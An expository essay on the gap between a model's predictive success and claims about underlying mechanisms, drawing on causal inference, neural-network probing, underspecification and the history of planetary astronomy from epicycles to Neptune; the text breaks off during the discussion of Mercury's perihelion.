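# What a model's predictive success can and cannot tell us about underlying mechanisms

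## From "X can be predicted from Y" to claims about mechanism

A predictive model is a rule that takes some facts, Y, and returns a guess about another fact, X. Weather services predict rain from air pressure, and hospitals use admission records to predict which pneumonia patients are likely to die. When such a model predicts well, people often conclude that Y drives X, or that the model has captured how X comes about. Both conclusions are about a mechanism, meaning the parts and causal relations that produce an outcome, whether in the world or inside the model. Statisticians have distrusted the step from prediction to mechanism for more than a century. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the statistician Karl Pearson's 1911 warning that "the equation to a curve" is not "a theory of causation". A model with the wrong causes sometimes even predicts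 better than the correct model.

### Measuring predictive success

Predictive success means predicting well on cases that were not used to fit the model. Cases used for fitting don't count, because a flexible model can memorise them. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, mention the extreme case, in which very large image classifiers fit randomly assigned labels even though there is no pattern to learn. Researchers therefore hold back a test set and score the model on that. The test cases usually come from the same source as the rest, such as the same hospital and the same years, so a good score applies to that population and may not hold for another.

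Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right, and it should be compared with a baseline. If 95 in 100 patients survive, a rule that predicts survival for everybody is 95% accurate. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so it can miss a dependence altogether. If a quantity M varies symmetrically around zero, M and its square have a correlation of zero, even though M completely determines its square. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) builds a proof on this example.

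R² is often called the share of variance explained, though "explained" has no causal meaning here. It compares the model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average of X. A value of 1 means no error, and 0 means no improvement on the average. AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on how common positive cases are.

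The scales are not interchangeable. If two binary variables, X and Y, are each 1 half the time and agree in 80% of cases, guessing that X equals Y gives an accuracy of 80% and an AUC of 0.8, while the correlation is 0.6 and R² is 0.36. The same data can fairly be described as "right four times in five" or "explains about a third of the variance".

### Information claims, world claims and model claims

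An information claim is the claim that Y carries information about X in the population sampled. For example, a falling barometer reading predicts rain, and anyone can confirm this on held-out days. But the reading is not the mechanism that produces the weather, so pushing the needle down does not cause rain. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) also uses a barometer to distinguish the reading from the mechanism.

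A world claim is the further claim that the prediction works because of a particular causal structure in the world. Countries with more breeding pairs of storks have more human births, and "storks bring babies" is a false world claim about that correlation. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, suggest land area as the common cause, since a large country has room for more of both. The error would matter to anyone who acted on it. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a government that imports storks to raise its birth rate.

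A model claim is a claim that the predicting system itself represents or computes something in particular. Suppose a program sorts chest X-rays into healthy and diseased with 99% accuracy. "It recognises the signs of disease" is a model claim, and the accuracy alone does not support it because, as *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* points out, the program may have learned which hospitals' watermarks go with which diagnoses.

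An accurate claim about how a model works can be false as a claim about the world. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, discusses a model that predicted the risk of death for patients who arrived at hospital with pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than the others. This fitted the records, because doctors sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they got more treatment. A correct description of how an asthma diagnosis lowers the model's risk score would be badly wrong if read as a statement about what asthma does to a patient with pneumonia.

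Su and Zhang checked a claim about models on AeroIntent, a benchmark in which classifiers are given short videos of drones and must identify each drone's intention. Although a high score should reflect how the drone moves, a classifier can apparently get a respectable score without using the motion. One that worked from appearance scored 0.66, while one that had only the path of the box around the drone scored 0.41. Su and Zhang did not alter a drone's motion to see whether the prediction changed, and they rate their own evidence at this level as weak.

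### Three structures, one set of data

In the earlier example, the two variables agree in 80% of cases. Both are 1 in 40% of cases, both are 0 in another 40%, and each kind of mismatch makes up 10%. At least three structures produce exactly these figures.

Three different mechanisms can make two binary variables, X and Y, agree with probability 0.8. In the first, X causes Y. A fair coin sets X, and Y copies X with probability 0.8 and takes the opposite value otherwise. In the second, Y causes X, so the coin sets Y and X copies Y in the same way. In the third, a hidden common cause, Z, drives both. A fair coin sets Z, X copies Z with probability 0.9, and Y independently copies Z with probability 0.875. X and Y then agree when both copy Z (0.9 × 0.875 = 0.7875) or both take the opposite value (0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125), for a total probability of 0.8.

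The best predictor in all three cases is to guess that X equals Y, which is right 80% of the time. A larger sample only makes the estimate of that 80% more precise. Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2016) give the general reason in *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables*. Any joint distribution of two variables factors equally well as $P(X)P(Y \mid X)$ or as $P(Y)P(X \mid Y)$, and a hidden cause can be assigned whatever distribution fits the data. This is underdetermination, where evidence fits incompatible accounts equally well (philosophers disagree about how widely it applies across science).

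Intervening on X shows whether it causes Y. Mooij and colleagues define a perfect intervention, written $do(x)$, as one that forces X to take the value x and leaves the rest of the system untouched. In their example, observing cars whose start engines happen to be broken is different from intervening by smashing the start engine of every car, and the state of the batteries may differ between the two groups. They define X as a cause of Y if forcing X to different values changes the distribution of Y.

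Suppose an experimenter sets Y to 1 in every case. If Y causes X, X is 1 with probability 0.8. If X causes Y, setting Y doesn't affect the coin that determines X, so X is still 1 with probability 0.5. The probability is also 0.5 if Z causes both, because X still depends on Z and setting Y doesn't change Z. If the experimenter instead sets X to 1, Y is 1 with probability 0.8 if X causes Y, and 0.5 in the other two cases.

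| Structure | Chance that X is 1 when Y happens to be 1 | Chance that X is 1 after setting Y to 1 | Chance that Y is 1 after setting X to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Y causes X | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Common cause | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting Y shows whether Y causes X but does not distinguish the other two structures, and setting X does. Fifty trials of each kind are enough to tell all three apart, which a million observations could not do. In fifty trials, a probability of 0.5 gives about 25 ones and a probability of 0.8 gives about 40, and chance typically shifts these counts by only three or four.

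X may also affect Y while Z affects both. In that case, observational data only put limits on the probability that Y would be 1 if we set X to 1. X is already 1 in half of all cases, and Y is 1 in 80% of those, which contributes 0.4. For the other half, we haven't observed what Y would be if X were set to 1, so the probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Since Y is 1 half the time without intervention, setting X to 1 could even make Y less likely to be 1, despite the 80% agreement.

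Selection can produce the same data without any causal link between X and Y. If we toss two fair coins many times, keep every matching pair, and discard three in four of the others, 80% of the remaining pairs match. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. Obesity is associated with higher mortality in the general population, but the relation could reverse among hospital patients, because an underweight patient may be thin from serious disease. Selection can also mislead an experimenter. If the experimenter forces the first coin to heads and filters the pairs as before, the second coin shows heads in 80% of the remaining pairs, as though the first had influenced it, but in only 50% of all the tosses.

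The example is not unusual. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that for almost all causal systems (the exceptions have measure zero), observational data do not determine some facts about interventions. In this hierarchy, the computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks questions by whether they concern seeing, doing or imagining what would have happened otherwise. Pearl (2018) argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that passive observation alone cannot reveal the effects of interventions, "regardless of how big the data".

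The word "alone" matters, because knowledge from outside the data can stand in for an experiment. Suppose a common cause is at work and somebody has recorded Z. The adjustment formula that Pearl presents,

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z),$$

averages over the values of Z. In the example Y is 1 with probability 0.875 when Z is 1 and 0.125 when Z is 0, whatever X is, and the average is 0.5, just what the experiment would show. The formula is right only if Z really affects both variables and no other common cause does. Pearl notes that the causal graph behind it has no testable implications, so the answer rests entirely on the assumptions.

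Some methods try to extract the direction of causation from the shape of the data, with the help of weaker assumptions. Chalupka and colleagues assume that the distribution of a cause is independent of the way its effect responds to it, and that no value of either is favoured in advance. For two binary variables the odds of "X causes Y" against "Y causes X" then come to

$$\frac{P(Y{=}1)\,P(Y{=}0)}{P(X{=}1)\,P(X{=}0)},$$

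which is exactly 1 when both variables split evenly. Lee and Spekkens (2015), in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, give conditions for another assumption, additive noise, under which the effect is a copy of the cause with random, independent flips. The 40-10-10-40 split satisfies the condition for each direction. It rules out only the case in which X and Y have no connection.

An even split is the least favourable case. When the variables are unevenly distributed, these assumptions can favour one causal direction. To test how often such methods find the right direction, Mooij and colleagues collected 100 real pairs of variables whose causal direction they could establish, such as altitude and temperature. One of the best methods they tried was right 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, with an AUC of 0.74. That is some evidence of direction, but it is a poor substitute for changing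 one variable and observing the other.

### Activations and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights fixed during training, and passes on the results. The numbers the network computes along the way for a given input are its activations. A probe is a small second model, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some property from those activations, such as whether a word is a noun. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Alain and Bengio liken probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, each used to check whether information about some factor is present there. If a probe succeeds on new inputs, the property is decodable.

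Probing repeats the inference from "Y predicts X", with a network's activations as Y. A high score supports the claim that the activations contain information about X, but it does not show that the network uses that information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses, and that a probe may detect a correlate of X, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech.

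A good probe score doesn't always reflect training, either. When Alain and Bengio probed a digit-recognising network whose weights were still random, the random layers alone cut the error from 8% to 2%. No layer can add to the information in the image, but a layer can make that information easier for a simple probe to extract. Probe results therefore need controls, which researchers have since developed.

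The direction of causation is seldom in doubt here, since the input comes before the activations, but the decoded information may not affect the output. Su and Zhang construct the simplest case in which it does not. The activations consist of two unrelated numbers, M and Z, and the classifier's output depends only on the sign of Z. A probe can decode M perfectly, even though M has no effect on the output. By Su and Zhang's definition, a classifier uses M only if setting M to different values changes the distribution of its outputs. This applies Mooij and colleagues' definition of a cause to the inside of a model.

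Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the model's activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment that split a model's activations into separate features and ranked them twice, by how closely they matched a probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Deleting the features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output substantially more than deleting the same number of random features or of features that ranked high only on the probe list. So the probe had picked up some information that drove the model's behaviour and some that affected it much less.

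A failed probe is no easier to interpret. The activations may lack the property, the probe may be too simple to extract it, or the sample may be too small. Su and Zhang calculated that, with their sample of drone videos, a correlation would have had to reach about 0.6 for their test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The highest they observed was 0.08, so there could still be a good deal of information that the test was unlikely to detect.

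## A regression in which the false model predicts better

In the three-structure example, the data gave no reason to prefer one causal account to another. Data can also favour the wrong account. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) shows that a regression that omits a real cause can predict new cases better than one that includes all the right causes.

A regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other variables. Suppose that a crop's yield, y, depends on the nitrogen, x₁, and the phosphorus, x₂, in the soil (the crop is only an illustration, since Shmueli's argument is algebraic):

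$$y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \text{noise}.$$

The noise stands for everything else that affects the yield, such as the weather. We don't know b₁ and b₂, so we estimate them from a sample of n fields. The true model predicts the yield from nitrogen and phosphorus, while the false model uses nitrogen alone.

### Noise, bias and variance

The expected prediction error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome in a new case. It has three parts:

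$$\text{error} = \text{noise variance} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance of the prediction}.$$

The noise would remain even if we knew the equation exactly. Bias is the gap between the correct average yield for a field and the model's prediction for it, averaged over all the samples we might have drawn. The prediction also changes from sample to sample, because each sample gives slightly different estimates of the coefficients, and variance measures the size of those changes.

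The true model has no bias, but it has two coefficients to estimate. Let both nutrients have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, and let σ² be the noise variance. Averaged over fields like those in the sample, each estimated coefficient adds σ²/n to the error, so the errors are

$$\text{true model: } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{2}{n}\right) \qquad \text{false model: } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right) + b_2^2(1-r^2).$$

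The last term is the squared bias. It is small when r is close to 1, because nitrogen can then stand in for phosphorus. The false model loses only the part of phosphorus that nitrogen does not predict, which is a share 1 − r² of its variance. Subtracting one error from the other shows that the false model predicts better when

$$b_2^2(1-r^2) < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With b₂ = 0.5, r = 0.9 and a noise variance of 4, the errors are as follows.

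| | True model, n = 50 | False model, n = 50 | True model, n = 100 | False model, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Total | 4.16 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 4.09 |

The false model predicts better when b₂ is smaller than the standard error of its estimate, meaning the typical size of the estimation error. Here, that happens with fewer than about 84 fields. With 50 fields the standard error is 0.65, so an effect of 0.5 is very hard to measure, and roughly one sample in five would give it the wrong sign. Assuming that the effect is zero then gives better predictions than estimating it.

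That assumption could be costly for a farmer. The false model, which predicts better at n = 50, gives phosphorus no effect, although each extra unit raises the yield by 0.5. It also overstates the effect of nitrogen by about 0.45, because its nitrogen coefficient absorbs most of the effect of phosphorus. These errors do little harm to the predictions as long as the two nutrients rise and fall together, but both would matter if somebody fertilised a field with only one of them.

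Shmueli lists the conditions that favour a false model of this kind: noisy data, omitted variables with small effects, highly correlated predictors, and a small sample or a narrow range in the omitted variables. These conditions are common in psychology and medicine. But the false model's advantage in the example is less than 1% of the total error, and it disappears with more data. Accuracy can still be evidence for a model, but the more accurate of two models is not necessarily the truer one.

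### Whether to put prediction first

Well before Shmueli's paper, Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the "data modelling" culture assume that a certain kind of equation generated the data, estimate its coefficients and interpret them as facts about nature. Those in the "algorithmic modelling" culture treat the process as unknown, try methods such as decision trees or neural networks, and judge them by their accuracy on new cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture, and thought this had led to many questionable conclusions, because coefficients describe nature only if the fitted equation imitates nature well. He considered predictive accuracy the most obvious check on that, and claimed that higher accuracy goes with more reliable information about the mechanism.

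One of Breiman's examples uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. A rule that predicts survival for everybody is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, was wrong 17.4% of the time. Variables 7 and 11 looked most important from its coefficients, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than the simple rule. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was wrong 12.3% of the time. To see which variables the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of each variable among the patients and measured how much the error rate rose. It rose most for variables 12 and 17, and a forest using either one alone was wrong only 14.3% of the time.

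This is a good reason to distrust the coefficients of a regression that barely predicts, but it is weaker evidence about what makes hepatitis fatal. Variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, like the nitrogen and phosphorus, and the forest predicts as well with one as with the other, so its accuracy can't show which of them affects survival, or whether either does.

The statistician David Cox made a more general objection in a reply published with Breiman's paper. He accepted that a black box is sometimes the best choice when the new cases resemble the old ones, but pointed out that people often want predictions for quite different conditions. His example was how cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10% would affect cancer rates in the United States. A model's accuracy on patients under current practice doesn't show that it can predict the effect of such an intervention.

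Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, accept that a truer model may predict worse, but still want psychology to put prediction first. They argue that the field has produced intricate theories of mental mechanisms with little or unknown ability to predict behaviour. Psychologists usually report how well a model fits the sample that produced it, which can be very misleading. In one of their calculations, a regression with 20 weak predictors and 50 people has an average R² of 0.45 on its own sample. The best possible equation would reach only 0.07, and the fitted one averages 0.02 on new people. Flexible analysis worsens the problem, because researchers who try several outcomes or sets of variables and report the result they like best are also fitting noise. Yarkoni and Westfall expect that concentrating on prediction for a time would eventually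 improve explanations too.

In *When are Purely Predictive Models Best?*, the philosopher Robert Northcott (2017) defends models that predict without explaining anything, and compares two ways of forecasting American presidential elections. Some political scientists use "fundamentals" such as economic growth, which might explain a result as well as predict it. Their best models miss the governing party's share of the vote by two or three percentage points on average, and often pick the wrong winner. These political scientists also disagree about which variables matter. In 2012, by contrast, several forecasters who combined opinion polls named the winner in every state and came within a few tenths of a point of Barack Obama's national share. Like a barometer, a poll is a good guide to what is coming, but it does not explain why voters preferred Obama.

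Northcott's other case is a practical counterpart to Shmueli's algebra. When European weather forecasters added the drag of mountains on the wind to their model, a realistic mountain height gave too little drag. They doubled the height because that brought the results closer to the observations. Small samples don't explain this, since forecasters have an enormous archive of past weather. The unrealistic height probably made up for errors elsewhere in the model.

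Northcott also argues that explanation requires empirical success, because explaining an event means identifying its causes, and we need some evidence that we have identified them correctly. Shmueli offers Darwin's theory of evolution as a counterexample, since it explains a great deal but cannot be tested for predictive accuracy in the usual way. But Northcott allows that the evidence can come from success in accounting for past events or in controlled experiments elsewhere. That makes the claim plausible, though on this view empirical success is only necessary for explanation, not sufficient.

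Hofman, Watts and colleagues, in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021), want to combine the two aims. A Computational Social Science Lab summary of the paper describes four kinds of modelling. For the crop, descriptive modelling would report how yield and phosphorus vary together, explanatory modelling would estimate the effect of adding phosphorus, and predictive modelling would forecast the yield of similar fields. Integrative modelling would use causal relations to forecast the yield in circumstances nobody has observed, such as a new fertiliser regime. Cox wanted this kind of prediction, and Hofman and colleagues find that it is rare. They suggest testing models across different domains and registering predictive analyses in advance.

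### Many equally accurate models

At n = 50, the errors of the two crop models are within 1% of each other. Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models have about the same accuracy, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 possible regressions that use exactly five, and usually many of them are within 1% of the best. Breiman gives three such equations as an example. Two share only one variable, and the third shares none with either. A researcher who had found only one of the three might have concluded that its five variables were the ones that mattered.

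Neural networks show the effect as well. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on the same simple data, with different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

*The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) describes the mistake of using models built for prediction as explanations without considering the trade-offs between the two. For example, Luo and colleagues trained a classifier that could tell men's brains from women's with 97% accuracy, and presented the few regions it relied on as the main differences between the sexes. But the method assumed that only a few regions would matter, so it was likely to produce a short list however many regions actually differed.

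Researchers can make the opposite mistake when several models disagree. In a 2021 preprint, Sanchis-Segura and colleagues trained five classifiers to predict a person's sex from the volumes of brain regions. All five were between 86% and 90% accurate, and their scores for the same people had an average correlation of 0.87. Because the classifiers seemed to rely on different regions, the team concluded that there are no universal male and female "brain types". Del Giudice replies that we should expect such disagreement even if sex differences are perfectly stable, because many brain measurements are correlated and different algorithms will select different ones.

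The ranking of the regions had a further problem, because Sanchis-Segura and colleagues took it from a second set of models trained to imitate the five classifiers. These imitations were also built for prediction, so some of the disagreement may have come from them. Del Giudice objects that the disagreement between classifiers is no evidence for or against the conclusion about brain types. He does not claim that the conclusion is false, and gives other reasons to doubt a simple division into two types. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues acknowledged the problem in the published version and partly changed their analysis.

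### Models that part when conditions change

Models with equal test scores may still behave differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out cases. Arbitrary details of the training then determine which model it returns.

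Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others at the start, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so only that difference can be estimated from case counts. An infection with β = 0.8 that lasts 2 days and one with β = 0.35 that lasts 20 days both grow at a rate of 0.3, so their early curves are the same. At the peak, however, the short infection affects about 8% of the population at once and the long one about 58%. More case counts from the first weeks would hardly help distinguish the two, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

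D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. They built 1,000 scores that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Some variants form clusters that nearly always occur together, and each score used a different selection of variants from these clusters. The scores did about equally well on new British participants. Their accuracy varied much more on participants from other backgrounds, and a score's rank in the British group was a poor guide to its rank in the other group (the correlation was 0.135). One likely reason is that a variant with no effect on eye pressure predicts it well only in populations where that variant usually occurs with one that does have an effect.

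In a larger experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The classifiers labelled an average of 75.9% of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The wider spread shows that the classifiers had learned different things, which the ordinary test did not reveal.

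D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model called BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. In every version, the correlation with human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.90. The versions differed much more in how closely their associations between occupations and gender matched the actual share of women in each occupation, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. A claim that "the model relies on gender" could therefore be largely right about one version and largely wrong about another with nearly the same score.

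A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to settle on when the data leave several possible. Researchers can learn little about this bias from ordinary test scores, so D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, in which researchers change the inputs in ways that matter for the model's intended use. A stress test can show that two models differ, but passing one does not establish that a model has the right mechanism, because several models with wrong mechanisms might also pass.

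### What very large networks change

Shmueli's example has far fewer coefficients than data points. Neural networks often have far more parameters than data points, which changes the usual trade-off between bias and variance. As a model grows, its test error typically falls at first, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. The error peaks when the model has about as many parameters as data points and can fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that point the error often falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Del Giudice explains that very large models tend to settle on solutions that are effectively simpler than those of models near the peak, so they can have both low bias and low variance.

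There is then less reason to leave out a real cause just to reduce variance. Del Giudice concludes that the main conflict in such models is between accuracy and interpretability, since they may capture the data's structure in a form that nobody can read. But low bias only means that the predictions match the average outcome for cases with the same inputs. In the three-structure example, the best possible predictor was the same whichever way the causation ran. Even if a network has learned that predictor perfectly, we still can't use the network to work out what an intervention would do.

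A larger model can also be more underspecified, because many different parameter settings fit the training data perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network with random, fixed weights in its first layer. Two such networks with different random weights have practically the same error on ordinary data, but a suitably chosen small shift in the inputs can triple the error of one and hardly affect the other.

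### Learning about the world from a predictive model

A model that is too complicated to read can still be informative. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, give an example using Portuguese students' grades. A regression predicts that a student's mathematics grade is 0.77 points higher for each extra point in their Portuguese grade. A neural network that uses all the available information about the students cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights can be interpreted this way.

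Freiesleben and colleagues propose analysing the network as a whole. A researcher can take students with a given Portuguese grade, average the network's predicted mathematics grades for them, and repeat this for other Portuguese grades. These averages estimate how the two grades are related in the population, and the researcher can also calculate how uncertain the estimate is. This is a sound way to derive an information claim from a predictive model, but without further assumptions it can't show that better Portuguese lessons would raise mathematics grades.

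More recent work keeps the same distinction. *To Explain, to Predict, or to Describe*, a 2025 commentary in *Statistics in Medicine*, supports deciding whether a research question is descriptive, predictive or causal before choosing a model. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on neuroscience and machine learning, discusses the idea that a causal relation should keep predicting when other things change, while an accidental correlation may fail. This idea connects prediction and causation more closely, and statisticians have used it to look for causal effects among genes.

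The essay's example is L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by increasing dopamine in the brain and can also cause headaches. An algorithm might predict a patient's improvement from the headaches. If doctors treated the headaches with a painkiller, that prediction would fail because the patient would still improve. The link between dopamine and the symptoms should still hold. But a relation that holds under one intervention might not hold under another, and the essay argues that finding the mechanism still requires researchers to measure and manipulate the parts of the system.

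## Epicycles, Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers cannot move a planet to see what happens, so they have had to judge theories of the heavens mainly by the accuracy of their predictions. Some of the most accurate theories had the wrong mechanism, and philosophers still use them to argue about what predictive success can prove.

### Circles on circles

In the second century, Ptolemy of Alexandria put the Earth at rest and gave each planet a large circle, the deferent. A smaller circle, the epicycle, travels around the deferent, and the planet travels around the epicycle. The combined motion sometimes carries the planet backwards across the sky, as Mars is seen to do for some weeks about every 26 months. *A primer on Fourier Series* (2025) points out that adding more epicycles, each travelling around the one before, amounts to a Fourier series, the modern way of building a curve out of steady oscillations.

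If we treat points in a plane as complex numbers, a planet carried by several circles is at

$$z(t)=\sum_n r_n e^{i(\omega_n t+\theta_n)}.$$

Each term is an arrow of length $r_n$ that turns at a steady rate $\omega_n$ from a starting angle $\theta_n$, and each arrow begins at the tip of the one before. Suppose a reasonably smooth path repeats after a time T. We can then use circles that turn a whole number of times, n, in each period, and find the size and starting angle of each from

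$$c_n=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T z(t)\,e^{-2\pi i n t/T}\,dt.$$

The exponential factor turns the whole picture backwards n times per period, which stops the nth arrow. The other arrows keep turning and average out to zero. With enough circles, we can make the error as small as we like for any path. The Wooster Physicists' *Wooster Epicycles* uses 100 circles to draw the letter W.

The method works just as well on the ellipses that Kepler later identified as the planets' real paths around the Sun. For an orbit of size a and eccentricity e (how far the ellipse departs from a circle), the position relative to the Sun is approximately

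$$z \approx a\left(e^{iM}-\tfrac{3}{2}e+\tfrac{1}{2}e\,e^{2iM}\right),$$

where M is an angle that grows steadily with time (the e with an exponent is the usual constant). This is an off-centre circle with one small epicycle that turns twice as fast. For Mars, whose eccentricity is 0.093, the error stays below 1% of the orbit's size, and two more small circles can bring it below 0.1%. Gravity appears nowhere in the calculation. The circles would fit equally well if angels pushed Mars along the same path.

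A fit to past positions predicts future ones only if the motion continues in the same way. Epicycles predicted well because the planets move with a few steady periods, and that is all we can safely infer from the fit. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* stresses that such a motion can be reduced to epicycles in more than one way, so the choice of circles is partly ours. In *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy*, Hanson rejects the idea that weak mathematics made Ptolemy's astronomy inadequate.

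Ptolemy used only one main epicycle for each planet, along with an off-centre deferent and an extra point, the equant, from which the epicycle's motion looks uniform. Because his model had so few parts, its success is harder to attribute to flexibility alone. Its main epicycles also corresponded to something real.

### Ptolemy, Tycho and Copernicus

Let S be the arrow from the Earth to the Sun and P the arrow from the Sun to a planet. Seen from the Earth, the planet is at S + P. In Copernicus's system, published in 1543, the Earth and the planets circle the Sun. Tycho Brahe proposed in 1588 that the Sun circles a stationary Earth while the planets circle the Sun. At every moment, S + P is the same in both systems, so both put every planet in the same direction and at the same distance from us. *Assimilation of Copernican Astronomy*, a chapter of Thomas Kuhn's *The Copernican Revolution*,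 calls them "precisely equivalent" mathematically.

Ptolemy's model of Mars has nearly the same form, with P as the deferent and S as the epicycle. He made the epicycle's radius 0.658 of the deferent's, and the modern value for the ratio of the Earth's orbital radius to that of Mars is 0.656. Ptolemy had in effect measured the size of the Earth's orbit relative to that of Mars, although he believed that the Earth stood still.

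However, a planet's direction does not determine its distance. If we double the length of both arrows, the planet appears in the same place in the sky, so Ptolemy could choose the scale for each planet separately. He placed the whole epicycle of Venus between the Earth and the Sun. Most of Venus's sunlit side would then always face away from us, so it could never look nearly full. In late 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a complete set of phases, so it must pass behind the Sun. This ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not Tycho's, in which Venus circles the Sun.

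An older reason to doubt Ptolemy was that each of his planets needed a circle synchronized with the Sun, and nothing in his theory required this. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes the philosopher John Worrall's argument that the planets' backward motion follows naturally from Copernicus's central idea, because we watch from a planet that periodically passes the others. Ptolemy had to add epicycles and adjust them to produce it. But the backward motion also follows from Tycho's arrangement, so it gives no reason to prefer Copernicus to Tycho.

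Evidence against Tycho's stationary Earth eventually came from the stars. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, an effect called parallax. Tycho found none, with instruments accurate to about an arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree), and Copernicans had to reply that the stars were enormously far away. In 1729 James Bradley reported that stars shift by about 20 arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute) to either side of their average position. He explained this by the Earth's motion, which changes the apparent direction of starlight just as walking makes vertical rain seem to slant. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel finally measured a parallax, of about 0.3 arcseconds. By then astronomers had concluded from Newton's mechanics that a body as heavy as the Sun does not circle the Earth.

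Here the underdetermination was temporary, but Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) gives a case that no observation could settle. Newton believed in absolute space, but his laws predict the same observations whether the solar system is at rest in that space or moving through it at any constant velocity. Such cases are easy to construct, but this one mostly suggests that Newton's predictions didn't need the idea of absolute rest. It doesn't show that the law of gravity has a rival that no observation could distinguish from it.

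### Neptune

By 1845 Uranus was about two arcminutes (roughly a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width) from where astronomers had calculated it would be. Their possible explanations included a resisting medium in space and a law of gravity that changes at great distances. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier first recalculated the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn and confirmed that they could not account for the error. He then assumed there was an unseen planet, used a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets to guess its rough distance, and solved for the mass and orbit that would leave the smallest errors in Uranus's calculated position.

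Johann Galle searched for Neptune in Berlin on 23 September 1846 and found it that night, within one degree of the position Le Verrier had given. John Couch Adams had made similar calculations in England. Neptune's discovery is one of the most famous predictive successes in science, but much of the calculated orbit was wrong.

| Property | Le Verrier's planet | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (Earth's = 1) | 36.2 | 30.1 |
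| Years per orbit | 217 | 165 |
| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Earth's = 1) | about 36 | 17 |

Le Verrier's predicted direction was right because Uranus had overtaken Neptune around 1822. Neptune had pulled Uranus forwards before that date and held it back afterwards, so the timing of the errors showed roughly where the unseen planet was. Le Verrier overestimated both Neptune's mass and its distance, but the first error partly made up for the second, and his elongated orbit brought the predicted planet closer to the real one in the decades around 1822. Galle's observation was therefore strong evidence that a planet was disturbing Uranus, but hardly any evidence for the rest of the predicted orbit.

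### Vulcan

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. The pulls of the other planets account for about 532 arcseconds of this motion per century. In 1859 Le Verrier reported an observed excess of 38 arcseconds per century, which Simon Newcomb later corrected to 43. At that rate, the excess alone would take three million years to carry the perihelion once around the Sun.

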